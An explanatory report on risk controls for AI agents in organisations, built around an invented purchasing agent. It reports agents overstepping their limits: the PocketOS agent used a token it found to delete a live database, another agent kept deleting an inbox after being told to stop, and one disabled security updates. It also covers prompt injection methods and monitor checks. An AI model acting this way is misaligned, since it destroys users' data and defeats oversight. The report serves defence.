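# Risk controls for AI agents in organisations before wide deployment, and the competitive pressure to deploy first

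## What AI agents do in organisations, and what a risk control is

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans a step towards a goal, acts through other software, observes the result and repeats, without a person directing each step. Companies and public bodies use agents to write code, answer customers' questions, process documents and take over routine office work. Some of these agents can change a customer's record or start a payment. Organisations that run them therefore need risk controls, which are measures that make a harmful event less likely, detect it, or limit and repair its damage.

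### The loop, and the parts around the model

Most current agents are built on a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model cannot open a mailbox or edit a database. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the ordinary software that lets it do such things. A "harness" repeatedly turns the model's output into an action and the outcome of that action into new input for the model. A "scaffold" gives the model access to particular tools and to extra modules such as memory, which holds information from earlier steps or jobs. The agent also needs credentials, the secret keys or tokens that other systems check before they let it in. Reid and colleagues use words like "planning" to mean only that the model produces the kind of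 output that people would associate with planning if a person had written it.

Suppose a manufacturer hands part of its purchasing work to an agent, and a supplier emails an invoice for 440 brackets. The harness passes the email to the model along with the agent's standing instructions. The model outputs a request to look up the matching purchase order. The harness runs the lookup with the agent's credentials and returns the record, which shows an order for 400. The model then outputs a request for the delivery note, although nobody wrote a rule telling the agent to check it when the quantities differ. The note shows that 440 arrived. In two more turns of the loop, the agent corrects the order and drafts a payment.

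Each step in that sequence happened only after the harness carried out a request and another system accepted the agent's credentials. Those are the two points where an organisation can most easily add a control.

A simple chatbot stops after its first output. It might explain how to reconcile the invoice, but a person then decides whether to do it. Conventional automation does act, but it follows steps set beforehand. For example, it pays an invoice that matches the order and delivery, and puts any other in a queue. Reid and colleagues point out that rule-based systems can also have loops, so a loop alone does not distinguish an agent from conventional automation. The difference is the agent's general-purpose model, which lets it handle cases that no designer listed but also means that no designer can list everything it might do.

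Most agents in companies combine fixed rules with some freedom of decision, according to Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) offers two measures for comparing them. "Action-space" is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. "Autonomy" is how far it can choose its own route to the goal, which depends on its instructions and how often a person steps in. An agent that investigates freely but can only read files has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy, while one that can wire money but must follow a strict script has a large action-space and little autonomy.

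Most agents in use in 2025 had limited autonomy. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners and analysed 86 systems in pilot or production use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and agents have become more capable since, so the figure describes early practice better than current practice.

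### The purchasing agent

The manufacturer's agent reads supplier emails, updates records and prepares payments. Its access looks like this:

| | What the agent can reach | Where the danger lies |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The shared purchasing mailbox and its attachments; purchase orders, delivery notes and contracts; supplier records | Anyone who knows the email address can put text in front of the model |
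| Change | The status of orders and invoices; suppliers' contact details and bank account numbers; the agent's own stored notes | One wrong account number misdirects every later payment to that supplier |
| Trigger | Emails to suppliers; draft payments in a weekly batch, which a finance employee releases | The firm cannot unsend an email, and a busy employee may release a batch without reading it |

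The agent cannot release money itself, but the middle row shows how fraud is still possible. If a fraudster gets a bank account number changed, the finance employee will later release an ordinary payment to the wrong account.

Reid and colleagues found two main patterns when they consulted firms in mid-2026: internal agents whose output staff can review, and customer-facing agents that firms confine to narrow tasks. The purchasing agent fits neither well. It works inside the firm, but much of what it reads comes from outsiders. That leaves it open to prompt injection, in which someone places text in an email or document so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

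### Risk, and how much of it to accept

Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, take over the US government's definition of risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". To compare one risk with another they multiply the probability of an event by the loss it would cause, and call the product the exposure:

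exposure = probability × loss

As an invented example, suppose the purchasing agent has a 4% chance each year of entering false bank details for a large supplier, and that this would cost the firm £250,000. The exposure is £10,000 a year. If a control blocks three out of four such changes, the probability falls to 1% and the exposure to £2,500. If the firm can also usually recover half the money from the receiving bank, the exposure falls to £1,250. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are applied. IMDA says plainly that there will always be some.

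A single average can mislead. A 1% chance of losing £125,000 in a year has the same average loss as regular small errors that cost £1,250 a year in total, but a finance director would view the two very differently. Quinn and colleagues therefore also plot the chance of losing more than any given amount. In their illustration, an organisation has roughly a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year.

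An organisation can usually estimate the damage an agent could do more accurately than how often it will go wrong, which is a reason to start from the table of access. Reid and colleagues describe the ways in which language models are unreliable as still "scientifically difficult to characterise". A fraudster can also keep rewording an email until one version works, so the probability of failure does not stay fixed at 4%.

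An organisation's most senior leaders set its risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk it is willing to take in pursuing its objectives. Quinn and colleagues distinguish this from risk tolerance, which is narrower and easier to check. The manufacturer might accept small clerical errors in return for faster invoicing, but not payments to fraudsters. A matching tolerance could be fewer than one duplicate payment per thousand invoices. If the residual risk is too high, the firm can add controls, share the loss with an insurer, or avoid the risk by not giving the job to the agent.

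### Kinds of control

Quinn and colleagues sort controls by what they do to a harmful event.

A preventive control removes one way the event could happen. For the purchasing agent, the finance system could reject any request made with the agent's credentials to change a bank account number.

A detective control warns that something has happened or been attempted. For example, the finance system could alert a named employee whenever the account number on an invoice differs from the one on file.

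A corrective control reduces the damage after something has gone wrong. The firm could keep every earlier version of each supplier record so that staff can restore the correct details within minutes. Staff could also ask the bank to recall the payment.

Their list also includes deterrents, which discourage would-be attackers. These may still work on the fraudster who writes the email, but Reid and colleagues note that the threat of dismissal or liability does not deter the agent. Reid and colleagues add two more categories. Foundational controls, such as logs and a separate identity for each agent, provide what other controls depend on. Assurance activities check that the controls work, for instance by attempting a forbidden change and seeing whether the system refuses it.

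A policy document is not itself a risk control. A rule in the staff handbook that agents must never alter bank details does not change an agent's access to them. The rule can settle who is responsible for a mistake, and it may lead someone to remove the access, which would be a control.

The model's training and instructions are a harder case, because they do make bad outcomes less likely. A model trained to resist suspicious requests is safer than one without that training, and the instruction "never change bank details" will often hold. IMDA's list of sample controls includes some prompts, such as telling the agent to check its plan against the user's instructions. But IMDA also warns that safeguards in the prompt can be bypassed or "forgotten", and for riskier actions it recommends blocking the tool itself rather than asking the agent not to use it. Google and several Singapore government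 agencies saw this problem in a trial of agents that operate a web browser. When testers planted harmful instructions in a third-party chatbot's replies, the agent sometimes followed them and went to arbitrary web addresses. A list of permitted websites, enforced outside the model, would have limited where it could go.

A risk control should still work when the model's output is wrong. The finance system's refusal meets this test, but the instruction does not, because it works only by influencing that output. A separate model that screens incoming emails partly meets it. The screening model runs outside the agent and can catch attacks that no fixed rule describes, but it will miss some.

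### Five categories of risk

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) set out a common list of what can go wrong in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which also advises starting with low-risk tasks. They use five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, so that an error or a break-in reaches further than it should.
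- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices in setting the system up, such as adding an unvetted component or checking permissions only once, at the start.
- Behaviour risks are those of an agent acting in ways its designers did not intend, whether through a misread request, a harmful shortcut to its goal or an attacker's manipulation.
- Structural risks lie in the connections between agents, tools and outside data, along which one failure can spread to other parts of the system.
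- Accountability risks follow from opaque decisions and scattered logs, which make it hard to establish what caused an action and who is responsible for it.

The categories overlap in practice. The agencies illustrate privilege risk with a procurement agent much like the manufacturer's. Its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and gains all of the agent's access, which is enough to modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity, so the privilege failure also causes an accountability failure.

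### Who can apply which control

Building and using an agent involves at least three roles, and one company may fill more than one of them. The model developer trains the model, the vendor builds the agent around it, and the deploying organisation uses the agent. IMDA holds that the deploying organisation remains accountable for what the agent does, whoever built it.

The model developer, the vendor and the deploying organisation can each apply different controls. Only the model developer can retrain the model to resist planted instructions. The vendor decides whether the harness can pause for a person's approval, whether it logs every use of a tool, and whether each agent gets its own identity. The deploying organisation chooses which systems the agent may enter, with what permissions, who approves what, and how staff will undo a mistake. In the purchasing case, the manufacturer doesn't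 need anyone else's permission to make its own finance system refuse bank-detail changes.

The manufacturer has less control over logging. If the vendor's product keeps no record of the agent's actions, the manufacturer can demand one in the contract, buy another product or give the agent less to do. IMDA describes how the drug company MSD limited what the agents built into its suppliers' software can do. By default, each agent stays within its supplier's system and cannot act across the rest of MSD's data.

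Some risks are beyond the control of all three parties. A supplier may use its own agent to write the emails that the purchasing agent reads, and the manufacturer cannot inspect or restrain the supplier's agent. Reid and colleagues build their whole framework around this lack of control. When agents from different organisations interact, an agent's owner has to rely on contracts and shared rules, and on the open internet there may be neither.

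### Where a pilot ends

Wide deployment means using agents on live systems across many teams or processes. A pilot is a bounded trial, but readers can infer little about the bounds from the label "pilot". Pan and colleagues grouped pilots with production systems in their analysis, and all six pilots among their case studies already served real users.

The bounds on an agent's use are a better guide. IMDA suggests that organisations gradually widen who uses an agent, which tools it has and which systems it can touch. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did roughly this with coding agents from October 2025. It began with its own employees, on systems that were not critical infrastructure, and barred the agents from MCP servers, a common type of connector between agents and outside tools. By May 2026 it was starting to extend the agents to developers in other government agencies,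 with contractors to follow, and to allow approved connectors one at a time. The first phase involved real work but kept tight limits on tools and systems. The spread across agencies can reasonably be called wide deployment, although GovTech was still adding access in steps.

For the manufacturer, a pilot might cover one purchasing team, forty small suppliers and invoices under £500. An employee checks every record the agent changes, and the finance system caps total payments to those suppliers at £20,000 during the trial, so the firm can't lose more than that to misdirected payments even if the employee misses every false account number. The pilot ends when the firm lifts these limits and lets the agent work across several teams or business units, even if the project plan still calls it a pilot. After that, only the agent's permissions and the firm's other controls can prevent a bad email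 from affecting the whole supplier ledger.

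## Limiting what an agent can reach: identity and permissions

The manufacturer's finance system can block the purchasing agent from changing bank details, whatever the model outputs. An instruction not to change them is less reliable, because the model may misinterpret it or give more weight to other text in its input.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises engineers to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Other software must treat the model's output like code from a stranger and check it before running it.

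### Prompt injection

Suppose a supplier emails to confirm a delivery date, and as a joke, someone there has added an instruction in pale grey type below the signature for automated assistants to end their reply with the word "marmalade". The harness passes the whole email to the model, and the agent confirms the date and signs off with "marmalade". This prompt injection is harmless, but someone could use the same place in an email to tell the agent to replace the supplier's bank account number.

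A purchasing clerk would see that the line came from the supplier and carries no authority, but a language model cannot reliably make that distinction, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model receives the firm's instructions and the supplier's words as one sequence and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it.

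He contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack by sending the database its command and the form's contents separately, so the database never runs the contents as a command. Models have no equivalent, and he thinks they may never get one. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" doesn't help much, because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

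Models have nevertheless become much harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no hint of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most real attackers would find it harder to succeed, because contestants could read the agent's conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for.

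Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reports that attackers had no success against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of this kind.

A low success rate is still weak protection when another email costs the attacker nothing. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

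1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one wording will probably resist a near copy. But successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Training on more attacks doesn't always help, either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports research in which it left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times over.

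David C advises planning for the remaining failures with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. He suggests that the job may not suit a language model if the firm can't tolerate the risk that's left.

### From a shared login to a check on every request

The manufacturer could connect the agent most quickly by letting it use an employee's login. The agent would then have all of that employee's access, and its requests would look the same as the employee's in the finance system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity with its own keys, and that systems reject any agent or key missing from a central register. A separate identity prevents little by itself, but it gives the firm an account that it can limit to narrower permissions and switch off without locking out an employee.

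The firm can then apply least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its current task requires, and only while the task lasts. The agencies mention two common breaches: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of just the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Access to the supplier database is too broad for the purchasing agent, which only needs to read one supplier's order and delivery note to check an invoice for brackets.

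The time limit calls for short-lived credentials. A key that never expires remains useful to anyone who finds it in an old file. The manufacturer could instead issue a token when the agent opens an invoice, and have it expire when the job ends or after fifteen minutes, whichever comes first. This protects against theft and forgotten copies, but not against someone hijacking the agent while its token is valid.

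Permissions can also go out of date during a job. Suppose the finance department freezes a supplier on suspicion of fraud while an agent is processing a batch of invoices. If the finance system checked the agent's permissions only at the start, the agent can still draft a payment to that supplier. A check at every request would stop it. The agencies describe an attacker who takes over a customer-support agent's scheduling component and then reaches billing and refunds because the agent still relies on approvals from start-up.

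These limits fail if the agent can edit them. An agent with administrator rights over user accounts can grant itself any permission it lacks, so the agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They would also require an expiry time and a record whenever one agent passes its authority to another. Otherwise the purchasing agent could pass a change it isn't allowed to make to a colleague's agent with wider rights. Giving the purchasing agent a separate identity doesn't prevent it from gaining access through a credential that somebody left where it can read it.

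### What the purchasing agent needs

The table compares narrow and broad access for one invoice. The broad grants are illustrations, similar to the excesses that the agencies describe.

| Task | Access needed | Access commonly granted | Worst result with needed access | Worst result with common access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Read that message in the purchasing mailbox | Read, send and delete in every staff mailbox | Planted text reaches the model | Confidential mail leaks or disappears across the firm |
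| Compare it with the order | Read that supplier's order and delivery note | Read all contracts and supplier records | Details of one order leak | A competitor learns what every supplier charges |
| Correct the order | Change the quantity and status of that order | Edit any supplier record, including bank details | One order shows a false quantity | Payments to many suppliers go to a fraudster |
| Prepare the payment | Add one draft, up to a set amount, to the weekly batch | Create and release payments | A false draft waits in the batch | Money leaves before any employee sees the payment |

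The manufacturer's agent has the narrow version of the permission in the last row, because only a finance employee can release the batch. It has the broad version in the third row, which lets it edit bank details. The firm could remove that right without affecting the invoice work, since matching an invoice never requires a new account number. If a supplier changes banks, an employee can update the details.

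To set up narrow access, someone has to work out what each task needs access to, and any permission they overlook will stop the agent halfway through a job. Granting one broad role avoids that work. In the agencies' procurement example, the organisation grants broad access "to reduce friction".

### The confused deputy

A warehouse trainee who isn't allowed to see supplier contracts asks the AI purchasing agent what the firm pays for brackets. The agent looks up the contract and answers. The contract system allows the lookup because the request is valid and comes from an account with the right to read contracts.

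Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to act for them. The agencies give a more damaging example, in which an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the insider isn't in the IT group allowed to delete them.

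The usual remedy is to send the requester's identity along with the agent's and allow only what both may do:

permitted actions = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

The trainee's question then fails, while a buyer who asks the same thing gets an answer.

Supplier emails are harder, because the person behind the text is an outsider with no rights in the firm's systems. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. No supplier may edit the firm's orders, so if the manufacturer followed this rule literally, its agent couldn't edit them after reading a supplier's email and could no longer do its job.

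The firm could instead split the work between separate roles, such as the "Reader" and "Actuator" that the agencies suggest. A reading agent would open the email, with no power to change anything, and pass on only the supplier number, invoice number, quantity and amount. An acting agent would receive those four numbers and never see the email. Fields that accept only digits would block the word "marmalade" or an instruction to change a bank account, but not a false quantity. The split also gives up some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive, because four numbers can't describe a damaged pallet.

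### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data its customers relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the most detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day.

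By Crane's account, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes away from live data, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

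PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says the company didn't know the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface other software uses to control Railway's services. The API didn't require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The volume also held Railway's backups of the data, so those were deleted too. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, after which PocketOS worked from the old backup until Railway recovered the missing data.

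That happened on the Sunday. Crane told ABC News that Railway's chief executive recovered the data within 30 minutes of finding out (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway had separate off-site disaster backups, which Crane hadn't known about when he wrote that three months of reservations were gone. Apparently all the data was recovered (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*).

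Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the API deleted the volume immediately. Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file and the token's original purpose. Cursor and Anthropic had not published their own accounts when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

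Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. One prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because the model generated it afterwards in reply to Crane's question. But if the rules were in place as he says, the case supports his conclusion that system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

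The two companies disagree about whether customers could limit a Railway token's access. Crane writes that every token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, but he concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have saved the database, because these limits control where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token that could manage domains but not delete storage. If PocketOS needed the token for its live services, a token limited to the live environment could presumably still have deleted the live volume.

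The control most likely to have prevented the deletion was keeping every credential that worked on production out of the files the agent could read, which PocketOS could have done without Railway's help. The agent would then have had no production credential to send with its command. Some users on X accused PocketOS of giving the agent too much access, and ACS, the Australian Computer Society, quotes Crane's reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it". For security purposes, an agent's access includes every working credential it can find, whether or not anyone meant it to have them.

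A token restricted to domains would have stopped the command, but Railway would have had to offer one. An approval step might have caught the command, and a delay before deletion would have made it reversible. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and Railway extended the delay to the API after the incident.

It is unclear whether staging and production shared the volume, and the agent said in its confession that it never checked. If they did, a staging credential might have been enough to delete the live data, and PocketOS would have needed separate storage as well. In a similar, earlier accident in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's production data while working in development. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones.

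Nobody attacked PocketOS, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection could have sent the same command. Better resistance to attack therefore doesn't remove the need to limit an agent's permissions.

### Harm within the permissions a task needs

Permissions can't prevent an agent from doing harm with only the access it needs for its job. Dziemian and colleagues built their competition around harmful actions of this kind. In one scenario, an agent sorts a user's email, and a planted message gets it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. An agent that manages an inbox may well need to mark messages as read. Removing that permission would make the agent less useful, and it could still leave the email out of the summary.

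This can also happen without an attacker. The agencies describe an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible, and which disables security updates because they require restarts. The organisation can remove the agent's access to updates if it has no role in them. But an agent that schedules updates has to be able to postpone them, and postponing them repeatedly has much the same effect as disabling them.

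The purchasing agent has the same problem even with the narrowest access in the table. Suppose a supplier delivers 400 brackets and bills for 440, and its email contains planted text saying that the delivery note is out of date. The agent changes the order to 440 and drafts the payment. It sends the finance system the same requests as it would if 440 brackets had arrived. The account, the order and the kind of change are all the same, and the permission check has no information about how many brackets are in the warehouse.

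Narrow access keeps the loss small. At £3 a bracket, the manufacturer overpays by £120, and no other supplier's record changes. But an agent that is deceived by the text once may be deceived by every invoice that contains it. The manufacturer could require a matching warehouse scan before its finance system accepts a higher quantity, which would catch this fraud. It would need a different check for a false price or a duplicate invoice, and some cases will depend on facts that none of its systems record.

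## Human approval of consequential actions

An approval step is a point at which an agent must stop until a person allows the action. The pause gives a finance employee the chance to do what no permission check can, such as ringing the warehouse about the false bracket invoice to ask how many brackets arrived.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend live supervision, in which someone watches the agent and can interrupt it, and review afterwards, in which someone checks the record and reverses mistakes. If the responsible person is away, an approval step holds an action such as a payment until they return. Under live supervision, the agent carries on in their absence, and a later review may happen only after the agent has sent the money.

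*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person "in the loop" is not a real control if they get the wrong evidence or review a change after it has been made. For example, an employee who releases a manufacturer's weekly payments can still stop them, but if the batch shows only suppliers and amounts, the employee can't see that the agent has changed a supplier's account number.

### Which actions should wait

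The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the purchasing agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Impact of a mistake | Likelihood of a mistake | Can staff undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Very small | Low | Nothing to undo | No approval |
| Correct an order by up to £250 | Small | Moderate, because it relies on suppliers' emails | Yes, until payment | No approval |
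| Change a supplier's phone number | Small | Moderate | Yes, in seconds | No approval |
| Draft a payment | Up to the amount drafted | Moderate | Yes, until release | Approval at release |
| Accept a price rise by email | Large, as it may bind the firm for a year | Moderate | Rarely | Approval before sending |
| Change a bank account number | Very large | High, because fraudsters aim for it | Only before the next payment | Agent has no permission; an employee does it |

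A rough calculation helps with the doubtful cases. An approval removes part of an action's exposure (probability × loss, counting only the loss that staff can't undo). If *c* is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops, then:

value of one approval = exposure × c

Suppose a review takes two minutes and costs £1 in wages, and the reviewer stops half of all wrong actions. If 1% of order corrections are wrong and each wrong one costs £120, an approval saves 60p on average, less than the £1 it costs. If 2% of price acceptances are wrong and each wrong one costs £20,000, an approval saves £200 on average. These figures are invented, and the share of wrong actions a reviewer stops is the hardest to know. That share also tends to fall as the firm adds more approvals, so unnecessary requests can make the necessary ones less effective.

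### Who decides

The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. Approval matters most when the agent has misjudged something. If planted text leads the agent to treat a price rise as routine, it can also lead the agent to treat approval as unnecessary.

An agent may ignore an instruction to ask first, just as it may ignore any other instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop.

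The agent can ask for more approvals than the firm requires, but it must not be able to skip any. The software that enforces the required approvals should tie each one to the exact action. Otherwise an employee could approve a payment of £480 and the agent could then submit one for £4,800. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed an approval screen that takes the details from a trusted record instead of the agent's description, and checks again if they change after the review.

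### The reviewer's day

Suppose the purchasing agent takes 400 actions a day and an employee needs two minutes to review each one:

400 × 2 minutes = 800 minutes, or 13 hours 20 minutes

If an employee spends two minutes reviewing each of an agent's 400 actions, the reviews take more than 13 hours, or nearly a full working day for two people. If only 5% of the actions are consequential and the employee reviews only those, the 20 reviews take 40 minutes.

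The saving depends on picking out the right 5%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. At the manufacturer's volume, that would take about four and five hours a day, respectively. A firm therefore can't work out how much review an agent will need from its accuracy alone.

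The number of actions needing approval can also grow after the firm has set its staffing. This can lead to what Reid and colleagues call "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can check and scrutiny weakens long before any particular failure gets past reviewers.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, such as releasing a payment because the agent marked it "matched". They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag, such as a duplicate invoice.

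Approval fatigue sets in when people have approved so many harmless requests that they stop paying close attention to them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also describes a slower problem. As the system takes over more work, people get less practice at the skills they need when it fails, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. An employee who hasn't matched an invoice by hand for two years may no longer know what a suspicious one looks like. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and having staff keep up the underlying skill.

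### How often people approve

Some of the highest published approval rates are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

These rates don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. But users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, likewise found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. People object to agents quite often, but seldom when asked to allow a single command.

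Many users also stop approving individual steps as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, as summarised by jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%, so experienced users seem to be replacing approval with live supervision. The default settings required approval for every action, so part of the change may only reflect users adjusting the product to their taste, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

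### Whether reviewers catch planted errors

A better test is to plant a bad request and see who approves it. Anthropic had an outside firm do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

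The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. Employees guarding their own firm's money might do better. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were equally low at the start. Anthropic was also using the results to justify an automated alternative.

Reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, according to an experiment by Hossain and colleagues in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests. Those who saw a conventional prompt describing only the next action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact action, the user's original restrictions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Another group saw the same facts arranged around a statement of what the action would bring about and approved 24.2%, although the difference between these last two groups could be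 chance. The improvement over the conventional prompt came with slower decisions, with a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and slightly more rejections of harmless requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to stay alert than an employee who sees one false invoice a month.

Finding a subtle mistake takes time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the basic tests. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others. Of the confidence ratings they gave for failed tasks, 79% were four or five out of five.

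Programming skill improved the results, but experience with agents did not. Beginners resolved 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. For the manufacturer, this suggests choosing a reviewer who knows purchasing over one who knows the agent.

Reducing the number of approval requests may not be enough to make people review them carefully. In Yan's study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for instance by reading private messages. Those who were asked about all 18 actions approved 40% of the oversteps. Another group first set rules for kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and received about 11 requests each, but approved 67% of the oversteps they were asked about. Yan recruited part of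 the second group separately, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people would review 20 requests a day carefully just because they would not do so with 400.

The manufacturer can measure reviewers' attention directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests sending them realistic false proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. One false invoice a week would give the firm its own estimate of *c*. The firm could also have the employee enter the quantity from the delivery note before seeing the agent's figure. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance.

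### Replacing approvals with automated checks

Anthropic's experiment is also the strongest evidence for taking people out of some approvals. Its automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and the rate did not change with the length of the session. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026.

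In auto mode, a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, then allows or blocks each risky one. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could sway it towards a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which could contain planted text. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the cases it missed, it identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

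The main objection is that a checking model may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose the purchasing agent gets 2% of its 400 daily actions wrong, which is eight a day, and the checker misses 10% of errors. If the two models fail independently, about one error gets through every day or two. If the checker misreads the same emails in the same way, all eight can get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from one family come close to failing together like this, because they share training data and design. Buying the checker from another company helps only partly, since *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families made errors less correlated but did not remove the blind spot.

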